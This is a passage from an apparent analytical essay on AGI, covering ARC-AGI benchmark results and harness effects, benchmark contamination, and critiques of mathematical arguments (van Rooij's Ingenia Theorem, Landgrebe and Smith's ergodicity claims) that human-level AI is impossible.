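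Even so, self-driving cars have trouble in unfamiliar situations. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, many Waymo cars stopped at dark traffic lights and blocked the streets. They were programmed to treat these junctions as four-way stops, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm, and the requests came faster than the staff could answer. A person can handle a broken traffic light after a few dozen hours of driving practice. Waymo's long experience has made its cars safer than human drivers on ordinary journeys, but the cars are still less flexible than people on unusual ones.

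Whether AGI needs physical skill depends on the definition.

| Definition or question | Does it require physical skill? |
|---|---|
| HLMI, in the AI Impacts surveys | Yes, because it covers every task |
| Full automation of labour, in the same surveys | Yes, because it covers every occupation |
| Metaculus's stricter AGI question | Yes, because it includes a robotics task |
| OpenAI's charter | Only if non-physical work makes up too little of "most economically valuable work" |
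| Google DeepMind | No, because it covers only cognitive tasks |
| Forecasting Research Institute | No, because it covers only mainly non-physical occupations |

A forecaster can therefore expect AGI in Google DeepMind's sense within a few years and HLMI decades later without contradiction. Very capable software could shorten the delay by designing better robots and training them in simulation. But companies would still have to build the robots, test them in real homes and factories, and find out which parts wear out, and faster thinking does little to speed up those steps.

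## Do rising test scores show general intelligence?

AI systems now do well on some tests designed to expose gaps in their learning, including games with unfamiliar rules. In September 2026, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on one such test, where the best score in March was 0.50%. This is strong evidence that models are getting better at handling new problems. But high scores on other tests have often been weaker evidence of general ability than they seemed, because developers can raise a score without making a model more generally capable.

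### Measuring ability instead of stored skill

When a person plays chess well, we can infer that they are good at learning, because nobody is born knowing chess. A chess program may have got its skill from its programmers. That is why Chollet (2019), in *On the Measure of Intelligence*, measures how efficiently a system acquires new skills, not how many it already has. Leaving out some details, his formula for intelligence is

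intelligence = average over tasks of (skill × generalisation difficulty) / (priors + experience)

Priors are the relevant knowledge a system starts with, and experience is the relevant new information it receives while learning the task. Generalisation difficulty, which runs from 0 to 1, measures how far a good solution to the final test differs from the simplest solution that worked on the practice examples. If the final test only repeats those examples, the difficulty is zero and the task adds nothing to the total, however well the system does. If two systems with priors of 0.1 reach the same skill on a harder task, but one needs experience of 0.4 and the other 0.9, the first scores twice as high.

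Nobody can calculate these quantities exactly, because they depend on the length of the shortest program that solves a task, and no general method can find that program. The formula is more useful as a guide to designing tests. Chollet concluded that the tasks should be new to both the system and its developers, come with few examples, be impossible to practise in advance, and rely only on knowledge that people have from birth or nearly so. He also wanted evidence that success on a test predicts success at real work, and acknowledged that his own test did not yet have it.

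*On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue about François Chollet's definition of intelligence, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but reasonably questions whether that is all people mean by the word. For example, a retired accountant can prepare a company's tax return and a bright ten-year-old can't, even though the child may learn faster.

### The ARC puzzles

Chollet's test, now called ARC-AGI-1, consists of puzzles on coloured grids. Each puzzle has about three examples of a grid before and after a change, and the solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. In one puzzle, a red shape moves towards a blue one until they touch. The puzzles require no language or schooling, only basic ideas about objects, numbers, geometry and purposeful action. Under the original rules, the solver had three attempts to get every cell right.

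An average ARC-AGI-1 puzzle takes people about 30 seconds, according to *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), a paper from the ARC Prize Foundation, the non-profit that now runs the tests. A puzzle from ARC-AGI-2, a harder set released in March 2025, takes about five minutes. In 2024 Solim LeGris and colleagues found that people solved an average of 64% of the puzzles in ARC-AGI-1's public evaluation set.

Machines took five years to catch up on the first set and about one year on the second. Competition entries must run on very limited computing power, so their scores in the table are not directly comparable with those of the large companies' models.

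| Test | Date | System | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2020 | Winner of the first competition | About 20% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2023 | Joint competition winners | 30% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 2024 | Best competition entry | 53.5% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | December 2024 | OpenAI's o3 | 75.7% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 2025 | Competition winner | 24% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | February 2026 | Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think | 84.6% |

The 2020 winner of the ARC-AGI-1 contest tried combinations of hand-written operations until one fitted the examples. By 2024 the best entries used neural networks that kept training during the test on each puzzle's examples. Language models that answered immediately did badly even as they grew larger, and GPT-4o scored only about 5% in 2024. Scores jumped with o3, which OpenAI had trained to reason at length before answering. ARC-AGI-1 therefore did detect an important new ability, and models that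 reason this way later became useful for programming.

Later scores may be due more to practice. *ARC-AGI-3* describes how a developer could have a model invent similar puzzles, solve them, check the answers and train on its successful reasoning, millions of times. After enough of this training, even private puzzles would be familiar. When ARC Prize tested Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning referred to green as 3 and magenta as 6, the code used in ARC puzzles, although the prompt had mentioned neither the code nor ARC.

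The model's training data evidently included ARC material, though this does not show how much it helped. Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026), in *ARC Prize 2025*, treat such familiarity as a new form of contamination, in which a model is familiar with the type of problem without having been trained on the specific answers.

### From 0.50% to 62.7% on ARC-AGI-3

ARC-AGI-3, released in March 2026, replaced the puzzles with simple video games. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells, can press a few keys or click on a cell, and has to discover the rules and the goal without instructions. Later levels combine what the player learned in earlier ones. Only 25 of the 135 games are public. The private games are harder and mostly work differently, so practising on the public ones helps less.

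ARC Prize says that humans can solve 100% of the games. Ten members of the public tried each game, and ARC Prize kept only the games that at least two of them completed. Each game has therefore been solved by someone, but a typical person would not solve them all.

The score depends on how many moves a player needs. If people who finish a level typically take h moves and the AI takes a, then

level score = (h/a)²

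up to a cap that limits the reward for beating people. An AI that takes twice as many moves as people gets 25% for the level, and one that takes ten times as many gets 1%. Later levels count for more. In a five-level game, the first is worth one-fifteenth of the total and the last is worth a third.

When ARC-AGI-3 was released, Claude Opus 4.6 had the best score, 0.50%. A model would get the same score by finishing only the easy first level of every game and taking 3.7 times as many moves as people. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol reached 7.8% by July. According to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, Astra scored 62.7% in September. A model that finished four of the five levels in every game, at a typical human pace, would score 66.7%.

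Astra has probably passed the average person on this test. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) uses ARC Prize's records to estimate that the average human tester scored 48% on the public games. Astra scored 62.7% on private games, which are harder for people too. OpenAI has an interest in a low human figure, but ARC Prize's data also suggest that many people gave up on games that others could solve.

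### Why Astra also scored 99.9%

A model plays the games through a "harness", software that passes it each new screen, carries out its moves and controls what it can remember. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* lists results from two harnesses. With the Standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. The Provider Adapter harness also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condenses long histories so the model can reuse earlier work.

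Astra's best score with the Provider Adapter was 99.9%, in a run that cost $18,817. The run that scored 62.7% cost $26,098. In another run with this harness, Astra used fewer moves than the human baseline on 96% of levels.

An experiment that OpenAI published in July suggests why memory makes such a difference. In the official harness at the time, GPT-5.6 Sol lost its private reasoning after every move, so it had to work out the game again each turn. It also lost access to its oldest moves as the record grew. When OpenAI retained the reasoning and summarised long histories, Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and it produced about a sixth as much text.

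Astra's results with reasoning effort set to "none" fit this explanation. It scored 96.7% with the Provider Adapter, far above its best score with the Standard harness. With the Standard harness, it scored 35.2% at "none" but only 17.5% at "low", perhaps because a model that can't reason privately writes more of its reasoning in its notes.

Many news reports compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out that these scores came from different harnesses, and that TNW had mistakenly made the same comparison. A fair comparison of the two models is Sol's 7.8% with Astra's 62.7%.

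The higher score, however, is more relevant to whether an existing AI system can learn the games. People can remember what they were thinking one move ago, and OpenAI uses the same memory features in its ordinary products. A harness built for particular games is much less informative. One from Duke University raised Claude Opus 4.6's score from 0% to 97.1% on a version of one game but left it at 0% on another.

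ARC Prize does not conclude from either score that Astra is AGI. It defines AGI as the ability to acquire any skill a human can, as efficiently as a human can, and Astra has shown such efficiency only in one family of small games. These games have fixed rules, and their goals are clear once a player has discovered them. Real work is often more open-ended, and people may disagree about what counts as success.

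The comparison with people also leaves out most of what went into Astra. The score counts moves within a game, but Chollet's formula also divides by what a system already knows. ARC-AGI-3 uses unfamiliar games to try to make that knowledge irrelevant. This makes training on similar games less useful but doesn't rule it out. The 99.9% run cost about $340 for each of the 55 games in the set, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about $13 for each game they attempted, plus $5 for each one they solved.

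### Scoring AGI by human abilities

Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, and a large group of co-authors took a broader approach in *A Definition of AGI* (October 2025). They define AGI as matching the range and proficiency of a well-educated adult's cognitive abilities. Their test is based on the Cattell–Horn–Carroll theory, which psychologists developed by studying which mental tests the same people tend to do well on. They divided intelligence into ten abilities, tested models on each, and weighted them equally. GPT-4 scored 27% and GPT-5 57%.

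| Ability, out of 10 points | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | 4 | 10 |
| Reasoning about new problems | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | 2 | 4 |
| Storing long-term memories | 0 | 0 |
| Retrieving long-term memories | 4 | 4 |
| Vision | 0 | 4 |
| Hearing | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | 3 | 3 |

GPT-5's scores for individual abilities are more useful than its total score. It got full marks for mathematics and for reading and writing, but none for storing long-term memories, the weakness behind much of the debate about continual learning. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that AI companies can hide such weaknesses, for example by using a very long context window in place of lasting memory.

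The equal weights behind the 57% score are a convention, and the last few points could be far harder to gain than the first fifty, so the score doesn't mean that GPT-5 is 57% of the way to AGI. An average also lets strength in one ability make up for the absence of another, while a job may require both. Fares Fourati makes this objection in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) and proposes averages that penalise uneven profiles. The strictest of these, such as multiplying the ten scores together, would give GPT-5 zero because of its missing memory.

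A deeper problem is that the theory describes people, whose abilities tend to go together. A short test of one ability is therefore a fair guide to a person's related abilities. Machines' abilities need not be linked this way, so a model that does well on a sample of reasoning questions may fail at other reasoning that would be easy for any person with the same score.

Some researchers prefer tests that are not based on human abilities. *SuperARC*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, tests whether models can find short rules that generate sequences of numbers. The sequences can become more complex without limit, which makes the test hard to exhaust or memorise. As the sequences became more complex, the models increasingly reproduced them instead of finding a rule. These models included Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now several generations old. The researchers do not necessarily expect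 people to do well on such tests, so a machine could fail this one and still be as generally intelligent as a person.

### Leaked answers and faulty questions

Developers can prepare much more for most tests than for ARC-AGI-3. Test questions and answers circulate online, and models train on enormous amounts of online text. Researchers call a test contaminated when a model has trained on its material. *Why machines will still not rule the world* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers hid one of the wrong answers to multiple-choice questions and had models guess it. Some commercial models succeeded, which is hard to explain unless they had seen the questions. A review of 55 studies found no method that reliably detects every kind of contamination.

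Landgrebe and Smith also cite the best-known recent case, SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 programming problems from real open-source projects. A program passes if it satisfies the project's own automated tests. Top models were scoring about 80% when OpenAI announced in February 2026 that it would stop reporting results. OpenAI had audited 138 problems that a strong model kept failing and found serious flaws in the tests or descriptions of 59.4% of them, including tests that rejected working programs. It also found that models from several companies could reproduce some of the official solutions from memory.

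The 59.4% figure applies only to the problems OpenAI examined, which a strong model had kept failing. Faulty tests are one of the most likely reasons for such failures, so flaws should be most common among these problems. OpenAI found about 82 flawed problems, or 16% of the full benchmark. The 362 problems it did not examine may also contain flaws, but probably at a much lower rate.

The flawed tests lower a model's score by rejecting working programs, while contamination raises it by letting the model reproduce memorised solutions. If all 82 flawed problems were impossible to pass without a memorised solution, a perfect programmer would score about 84%, and a model that scored much higher would probably have remembered some solutions. The benchmark therefore can't distinguish skill from memory at the top of its range.

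A newer benchmark, SWE-bench Pro, was designed with more precautions against contamination. When it was released in 2025, leading models scored about 23% on it, compared with more than 70% for similar models on SWE-bench Verified. Landgrebe and Smith find the contrast striking but concede that the new problems are also longer and harder. Difficulty probably explains much of the gap, because OpenAI reported 55.6% for GPT-5.2 a few months later.

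Developers can also raise scores by choosing what to publish. Singh and colleagues found that some companies had privately tested many versions of a model on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two anonymous answers, and published only the best result. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. Even if all 27 had been equally good, the highest-scoring one would have benefited from luck. This is an example of Goodhart's law, usually stated as the rule that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

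Landgrebe and Smith cite these failures to reject benchmark scores as evidence for AGI, as part of their wider argument that AGI is impossible. Their criticism is strongest for older tests with public questions, and much weaker for the private games of ARC-AGI-3 or mathematics problems that models attempt within hours of publication. Sarma and colleagues recommend more tests of this kind, with closely guarded questions or new ones every month. They note that models often master a leading benchmark within two years of its release, but Astra reached 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3 in less than six months.

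### Research without an answer key

Almost all these tests have answers that a computer can check. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (July 2026), Kirgis and colleagues tested agents on work closer to a researcher's job. They gave agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 the research questions from two unpublished papers written for NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, so the agents could not have learned the answers in training. The agents did all the engineering, but the papers' original authors rejected both results. A repeat of one of the projects with GPT-5.6 Sol had a similar outcome.

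Two projects are too few to give a reliable success rate. The judges may also have been harder to satisfy because they had answered the same questions in their own way, and neither model was as capable as Astra. Still, the outcome fits METR's finding that models are weaker at tasks that call for judgement. Writing code and running experiments used to take up much of a researcher's time, so it is a considerable achievement for a model to do all of it. But programming scores do not measure whether a system can produce a result worth accepting, and a system that cannot do so still needs a researcher to direct it.

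### Have the sceptics moved the goalposts?

People who expect AGI soon complain that sceptics change their standards whenever a machine meets them. Pamela McCorduck, who chronicled the early decades of AI, observed that each time somebody got a computer to do something clever, critics said that it wasn't thinking. Chollet replies that the critics had a point, because playing chess well requires general intelligence only from someone who has to learn the game as people do. The intelligence behind a chess program was mostly its programmers'. On this account, each success showed that a test had measured a narrower skill than people had assumed.

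That is true of Deep Blue but less convincing for ARC-AGI-3, which Chollet helped design to measure learning itself. At the 2025 preview, the team wrote, "As long as that gap remains, we do not have AGI", according to The Decoder's *New ARC-AGI-3 benchmark shows that humans still outperform LLMs*. The gap on this test has since closed, at least with the Provider Adapter, but ARC Prize still says Astra is not AGI.

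Strictly speaking, ARC Prize has not changed its position. It had treated the gap as proof that AGI was missing, but it never promised that closing the gap would prove AGI had arrived, and it said at the full launch that mastering the games would not be proof of AGI. It has also admitted that it was wrong to expect AI to need many more moves than people even after learning to solve the games, since Astra needed fewer. On OpenAI's launch page, *GPT-6 Astra*, ARC Prize president Greg Kamradt calls the model "a meaningful step change." The charge of moving the goalposts better fits critics who dismiss each result without saying what would change their minds.

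Chollet wrote in December 2024 that AGI will have arrived when nobody can create tasks that are easy for ordinary people but hard for AI. This standard is demanding but fixed, and each new ARC test has stayed hard for AI for less time. If AI also masters ARC Prize's next test within months, there will be little left to learn from puzzles and games. It will then be more useful to check, as Chollet called for in 2019, whether the models that learn unfamiliar games fastest also do best at unfamiliar work.

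## Has human-level AI been proved impossible?

Test results describe only existing systems, so they can't rule out AGI in the future. Two groups of researchers claim to have ruled it out with mathematics. Van Rooij and colleagues argue that learning human-like behaviour from data takes more computation than any engineer could supply. Landgrebe and Smith argue that people and their surroundings change in ways no mathematical model can capture, and that computers can only run mathematical models. Neither argument proves that AGI is impossible. The first depends on a theorem about learning in general that may not apply to human behaviour, and the second shows only that success isn't guaranteed.

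### An engineer with every advantage

Van Rooij and colleagues imagine an engineer, Dr. Ingenia, who wants to build a human-like AI by machine learning. Ingenia has error-free data and can use any learning method, including ones nobody has invented yet. The argument assumes that human thinking is a form of computation, so a suitable program must exist. If the task is infeasible even under these conditions, it should be even harder for real engineers, who work with messy text from the internet.

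The data consist of pairs, each made up of a situation and something a person did in it, both written as strings of 0s and 1s. Ingenia has to find a program of at most K bits, where K represents the available memory. The program describes an algorithm A that must satisfy

Pr[A(s) ∈ Bₛ] ≥ |Bₛ|/|B| + ε(n), for situations s drawn from Dₙ

Dₙ is the distribution of human data, and n is the maximum length of a situation's description. A(s) is what the algorithm does in situation s. B is the set of all possible behaviours, and Bₛ is the subset a person might show in situation s. The fraction |Bₛ|/|B| is the chance that a randomly chosen behaviour looks human, and ε(n) is the margin by which the algorithm has to beat that chance. Ingenia's method only has to work with probability δ(n). Both ε(n) and δ(n) may shrink as situations become more complicated, but for large n they must stay above 1/nᵈ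 for some fixed d.

This is a very low bar. If ten out of 1,000 possible behaviours are human-like, a random choice succeeds 1% of the time. With n = 100 and d = 2, the margin is 1/10,000, so an algorithm that acted like a person 1.01% of the time would pass.

### How the proof works

A problem is tractable if some method can solve it in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input size n, such as n². An intractable problem might take 2ⁿ steps. When n is 100, n² is 10,000, but 2¹⁰⁰ is about 10³⁰. A computer doing a billion billion steps a second would need about 40,000 years to complete 2¹⁰⁰ steps.

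To show that Ingenia's task is intractable, van Rooij and colleagues connect it to another problem, Perfect-vs-Chance. The solver sees examples, each a string of n bits with a label of 0 or 1, and knows in advance that one of two things is true. Either some efficient program of at most k bits predicts every label correctly, or no program that small does noticeably better than a coin toss. In the second case, the success rate is at most

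1/2 + 1/2^(n^(1−c))

where c is a constant between 0 and 1. The second term soon becomes negligible as n grows. The solver has to decide which case applies.

The computer scientist Shuichi Hirahara proved in *NP-Hardness of Learning Programs and Partial MCSP* (2022) that telling these two cases apart is NP-hard, even though they are so different. This means that it is at least as hard as every problem whose proposed solutions a computer can check quickly, such as filling in a very large sudoku.

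The rest of the proof is by contradiction. Suppose Ingenia had a fast method for learning human-like behaviour. Someone could treat the strings in Perfect-vs-Chance as situations and the labels as behaviours, run Ingenia's method on them, and test the resulting program on fresh examples. The method will sometimes find a program that beats a coin toss if a perfect program exists, but never if no good program exists. Repeating the process reduces the chance of missing a program that exists. If each run succeeds 1% of the time, for example, the chance that 500 runs all fail is 0.99⁵⁰⁰, or less than 1%.

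Ingenia's method would therefore solve Perfect-vs-Chance quickly, which should be impossible, so no such method can exist. Van Rooij and colleagues call this result the Ingenia Theorem. It depends on the assumption that NP-hard problems have no fast solution, even for methods that use random choices. Nearly all computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it.

### What van Rooij and colleagues conclude

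They conclude that AGI cannot be inevitable, and that anything engineers build in the next few decades is "astronomically unlikely" to resemble a human mind. They say the same of single abilities such as language and reasoning, which people can apply to an unlimited range of situations. They also argue that building a mind piece by piece would not help, because a fast way to make the pieces and join them would also be a fast way to make the whole.

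On this view, today's AI systems are "decoys" that seem human only because nobody has tested them strictly enough. Van Rooij and colleagues worry most about the effect on psychology, where some researchers use language models in place of human participants. In June 2026, van Rooij and Olivia Guest repeated the result in *Combining Psychology With Artificial Intelligence*, adding that the sun will die out before machine learning produces AGI. They did not address the main objection to the proof, published two years earlier.

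### Guerzhoy's objection

The computer scientist Michael Guerzhoy (2024) raises that objection in *Barriers to Complexity-Theoretic Proofs that "AGI" Using Machine Learning is Impossible*. He points out that the letter D stands for the distribution of human behaviour in the description of Ingenia's task, but in the proof it stands for any distribution that a computer can sample from quickly.

Ingenia's method only has to work on human behaviour. The proof runs it on data from Perfect-vs-Chance, which may not resemble human behaviour at all. If the method fails on those data, it does not solve Perfect-vs-Chance, and there is no contradiction. The proof works if the method has to succeed on every distribution, but then it only shows that no fast method can learn every rule from examples, which theorists have known since the 1980s.

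Guerzhoy illustrates the problem with ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. If the situations are photographs and the behaviours are the 1,000 labels a program can choose from, the same steps would show that learning to label these photographs is intractable, because the proof uses no facts about human behaviour. But in 2012, after less than a week of training on two graphics cards, AlexNet's first guess was right about 60% of the time, compared with 0.1% for a random guess.

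Either the proof is wrong, its formal version of the task does not capture what "intractable" should mean, or AlexNet did something intractable. Guerzhoy considers the last possibility remote. He also gives the example of learning to tell whether a picture's average brightness is above or below 128 on a scale from 0 to 255. A program can check this in one pass through the pixels, and the rule is easy to learn, yet the proof would apply to this task as well. Because the example works for pictures of any size, it avoids a possible objection to the AlexNet case, that ImageNet is a fixed collection whereas intractability is about what happens as n grows.

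Human behaviour follows patterns. People's chess moves follow the rules of chess, and their sentences mostly follow grammar. A learner can use such patterns if it has a suitable "inductive bias", a built-in tendency to prefer some rules over others. For example, convolutional networks learn quickly from photographs because their design suits the structure of natural images. Van Rooij has emphasised that the proof covers only distributions a computer can sample from quickly. Guerzhoy replies that this excludes very little, since a quick program can also produce strings that no person would write.

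He compares the error to a well-known mistake about logic puzzles. In the satisfiability problem, a computer has to choose "true" or "false" for each variable so that a long list of conditions holds. The general problem is NP-hard, but it is easy when each condition mentions only two variables. Showing that a particular puzzle is hard therefore requires examining that puzzle. Likewise, van Rooij and colleagues would have to show that human behaviour is among the distributions that are hard to learn.

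### Could someone repair the proof?

Researchers could try to repair the proof by defining human-like behaviour precisely and proving that it is hard to learn, or by finding some part of it that no fast method can learn. Encryption is an obvious candidate, because good codes produce results that look random. People can encrypt a message by hand with a one-time pad, a secret list of random numbers that they use only once. No machine could learn to predict the result without seeing the list, but another person couldn't either, so the machine's failure would be weak evidence about its intelligence. If the training data included the list and the person's working, the task might become easy.

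Guerzhoy argues only that this proof does not establish its conclusion, and he is right. He does not claim that AGI is feasible or that learning human behaviour is tractable, and he leaves open whether a different proof could succeed. He agrees that nobody has shown AGI to be inevitable, and he accepts that researchers may never find an inductive bias good enough to produce it.

The limit on program size causes another difficulty. Hirahara notes that, in his hard problems, it is easy to find a rule that fits the data by solving simultaneous equations. The hard part is deciding whether a sufficiently short program can express the rule. But Ingenia would accept a human-like AI that used somewhat more memory than planned. Van Rooij and colleagues could avoid this difficulty by using other results, which show that learning can be hard without such a limit if certain codes are unbreakable. But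 those results also concern specially constructed data, so Guerzhoy's objection would still apply.

Even a repaired proof would not show that AGI is out of reach for decades. Intractability describes how fast the number of steps grows with the size of the input, which doesn't determine how many steps are needed in the situations people actually face. A method that takes 2^(n/1,000) steps on an input of size n is exponential, but it needs only about 1,000 steps when n is 10,000. A claim about decades would require actual numbers for human situations, which the theorem does not provide.

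Van Rooij and colleagues also say that existing systems fail to meet even this low standard, but that seems plainly false for written language at the lengths people normally use. When a language model continues a piece of text, it chooses from a vocabulary of perhaps 100,000 tokens and nearly always picks one that a person might have written, which is far better than chance. Van Rooij and colleagues could answer that text is only a small part of human behaviour, and that performance must hold up as situations become more complicated. But then they cannot infer from the theorem that systems will fail at any particular level of complexity.

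The existence of human beings is also hard to reconcile with the broader claim that nobody could make a human-like mind in practice. Children come to behave like other people after some years of watching and taking part, starting with brains shaped by evolution, which had limited resources. *Computation complexity of AGI design*, a LessWrong post, raises this problem for a similar conjecture and finds only one remaining explanation, that evolution was extraordinarily lucky. This is the selection effect Shulman and Bostrom described. Evolution did not learn from samples of human behaviour, so it isn't a counterexample to the theorem itself, but it does show that a physical process can produce human minds without solving Ingenia's problem in full generality.

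### Landgrebe and Smith on complex systems

In their book *Why Machines Will Never Rule the World* (2022), Landgrebe and Smith argue that computers run algorithms, and that algorithms carry out mathematical models. They conclude that if nobody can adequately model a system, no amount of computing power will reproduce its behaviour.

They divide systems into "logic systems", whose behaviour explicit equations can capture, and "complex systems", which they think mathematics can describe only partly and for limited purposes. A complex system keeps exchanging energy with its surroundings, its parts affect one another, and the range of states it can be in may change. People and the societies they live in are complex systems. Conversation is one of their main examples, because each remark can change what the speakers want and what their earlier words mean.

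The mathematical core of the argument is a property called ergodicity. A process is ergodic if following one example for a long time gives the same average as looking at many examples at once. For example, 6,000 rolls of one die and one roll each of 6,000 dice both average about 3.5. In a non-ergodic process the two averages can differ, so what happens to one individual may depend on where it started and what has happened to it since.

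Landgrebe and Smith borrow an example from the physicist Ole Peters. A player's money is multiplied by 1.5 or by 0.6 each round, with equal probability. The average multiplier is

(1.5 + 0.6)/2 = 1.05

so the average wealth of a large group grows by 5% a round. But a player who starts with $100, wins once and loses once has $90, whichever comes first. Over a long game, wins and losses tend to balance, and the typical multiplier per round is

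√(1.5 × 0.6) ≈ 0.949

which is a loss of about 5%. After 100 rounds, the average player would have about $13,000, while a player with 50 wins and 50 losses would have 52 cents. Only about 14% of players would finish with more than they started with. The average is high because a very few of them become enormously rich.

### From the gamble to machine learning

Training makes a model's average error small on a set of examples. With N examples, that average is

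(1/N) × [ℓ(f(x₁), y₁) + … + ℓ(f(x_N), y_N)]

where f(x) is the model's answer to input x, y is the right answer, and ℓ measures how bad the mistake is. Statistical theory can guarantee similar performance on new cases if they come from the same distribution as the examples. Landgrebe and Smith argue that human life never satisfies this condition. The situations a model meets after training will always include some that the training data did not represent, so good results on past data guarantee nothing about future ones.

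The guarantee does fail, but a model without a guarantee can still work. GPT-6 Astra learned to play most of the private games in ARC-AGI-3, which differ from the public ones. Whether a model can handle a change depends on how much changes and on what the model has learned. It may do well if new situations share enough structure with old ones.

Their gamble also doesn't show that non-ergodic processes are impossible to learn. A machine could learn both multipliers and their odds from a few hundred rounds, because the rules stay the same even though any one player's future wealth is uncertain. It could then advise players to stake only a quarter of their money each round, which would turn the typical loss of 5% into a gain of about 0.6%. Landgrebe and Smith acknowledge that the example is much simpler than a real complex system and warn against generalising from it, so it doesn't support their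 claim about real systems.

Weather is a better test, since the atmosphere has most of the properties Landgrebe and Smith list. In 2023 Google DeepMind published GraphCast, a neural network trained on 39 years of past weather. It made more accurate ten-day forecasts than the leading conventional system on 90% of the measures its developers compared. GraphCast is only a partial model, and no model can predict the weather on a given day next year. Landgrebe and Smith accept that partial models are possible and count language models among them. They therefore need to show that AGI requires a complete model, which is much harder than showing that complete models are unavailable.

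### If brains are physical, can a computer simulate one?

Many people think that physics alone refutes claims of this kind. A brain is a physical system, physical systems obey laws, and a computer can calculate what those laws imply. In 1985 the physicist David Deutsch proposed that a universal computer could perfectly simulate any finite physical system. He had a quantum computer in mind, because ordinary computers cannot do this for quantum systems in the strict sense he intended. In quantum mechanics, a closed system changes over a time t according to

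U(t) = e^(−iHt/ħ)

where H describes the system's energy, i is the square root of −1, and ħ is a constant of nature. U(t) turns the system's present state into its later one. If a computer can calculate this for any physical system, it can do so for a brain.

Landgrebe and Smith give three answers. First, Deutsch's principle is an unproved conjecture about physics. Second, even if it is true, simulating a brain would require knowing H and the exact starting state of about 10²⁶ particles, along with the surroundings that keep affecting them. Third, a perfect simulation would follow only one path of a non-ergodic system and would not predict an open-ended world. They stress that they are materialists about the mind.

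Their second answer is a good reason to doubt that anyone will copy a brain particle by particle. But proponents of brain emulation hope instead to model cells and synapses, because a brain's behaviour probably does not depend on the position of every particle. People who found Carlsmith's lower estimates plausible made a similar assumption. Missing measurements are also a practical obstacle, and they do not show that AGI is mathematically impossible.

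The third answer fails because a simulated person would not need to predict the whole world, which real people can't do either. If the simulation could see, hear and respond as the original person would, it would have that person's general intelligence even though its future was uncertain.

Landgrebe and Smith are more convincing when they reject another common argument, that a neural network could represent human intelligence because a large enough network can approximate any continuous function over a bounded range of inputs. As they point out, this mathematical result from the late 1980s does not show that training will find the right weights. It also applies only to a fixed relationship between inputs and outputs.

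### Does the argument rule out human intelligence too?

People also learn from the past and then act in a world that has changed. If past experience cannot prepare a machine for new situations, it is unclear how it could prepare people. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the human brain can respond suitably to non-ergodic processes "without any preparation", and they call this ability intelligence.

But evolution and a long childhood prepare human brains very well. Animals often do badly when the world changes in a way that neither evolution nor experience prepared them for. Newly hatched sea turtles, for example, find the sea by crawling towards the brightest part of the horizon, so near towns they crawl towards the street lights. People are much more flexible than turtles, probably because they have better ways of learning and reasoning, but Landgrebe and Smith do not show that machines can't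 acquire those.

The brain may cope with unfamiliar situations because it is itself a complex system and does not work by running a mathematical model. But an engineer would not necessarily have to write down a model of the brain to build something that copes equally well. Nobody wrote equations for what the image classifier AlexNet learned about photographs, and evolution produced the brain without any model. Ruling out AGI would require identifying something brains do in unfamiliar situations and proving that no trained system could do it.

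The computer scientist and philosopher William Rapaport made a related criticism in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, his 2024 reply to the book. He argued that Landgrebe and Smith had shown at most that AGI is impossible in practice with current mathematics, and that AGI may not need a perfect model of human thinking.

Landgrebe and Smith predict that tests with new, carefully guarded questions will show that machines can't cope with sequences of tokens missing from their training data. Taken literally, this is already wrong, because most long prompts are new sequences and models answer many of them well. Landgrebe and Smith cite *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), in which Apple researchers found that the accuracy of reasoning models collapsed on harder versions of puzzles such as the Tower of Hanoi. Critics replied that the models had run out of room to write down the answer,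 which takes 32,767 moves with 15 discs. Astra's results on ARC-AGI-3 are newer evidence against the prediction, though the benchmark's games have fixed rules, which ordinary life often lacks.

They also argue that machines could never learn the practical skills people use without conscious thought, because no suitable training data could exist. V-JEPA 2's success with 62 hours of robot recordings suggests otherwise for simple movements. Much human skill remains unrecorded, but robots can collect data by trying things, as children do.

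### What would the arguments rule out if they were sound?

If the Ingenia Theorem did apply to human behaviour, it would count against building a system that does most cognitive work, as well as convincing imitations of people. Such a system would often give answers that a person might give, so it would easily beat chance. The theorem would therefore count against any fast method of producing it from behavioural data, which is the route AI companies are taking. Copying a brain from a detailed scan, the most literal way to replicate human intelligence, could still be possible, because a scan contains information that Ingenia does not have.

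Landgrebe and Smith's argument, by contrast, would rule out an exact copy of a person and any assurance that a trained system will handle whatever happens in the future, but not a system that does a great deal of useful work and sometimes fails. They themselves describe language models as very effective in software engineering when people carefully review the output. Whether such a system could become general enough to count as AGI would depend on how often it failed and how quickly it could adapt, neither of which their mathematics settles.

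## Could the scale of the engineering delay AGI for decades?

AGI can be possible and still take a very long time to build. In October 2011 Paul Allen, a co-founder of Microsoft, and the computer scientist Mark Greaves argued in *MIT Technology Review* that human-level AI was unlikely by 2045 because science gets harder as it advances. Newer arguments for a long delay are based on the supply of chips, electricity and money, or on the number of things that all have to go right. Each depends on an assumption about how quickly the work will go, which could be wrong if AI does much of it.

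### The complexity brake

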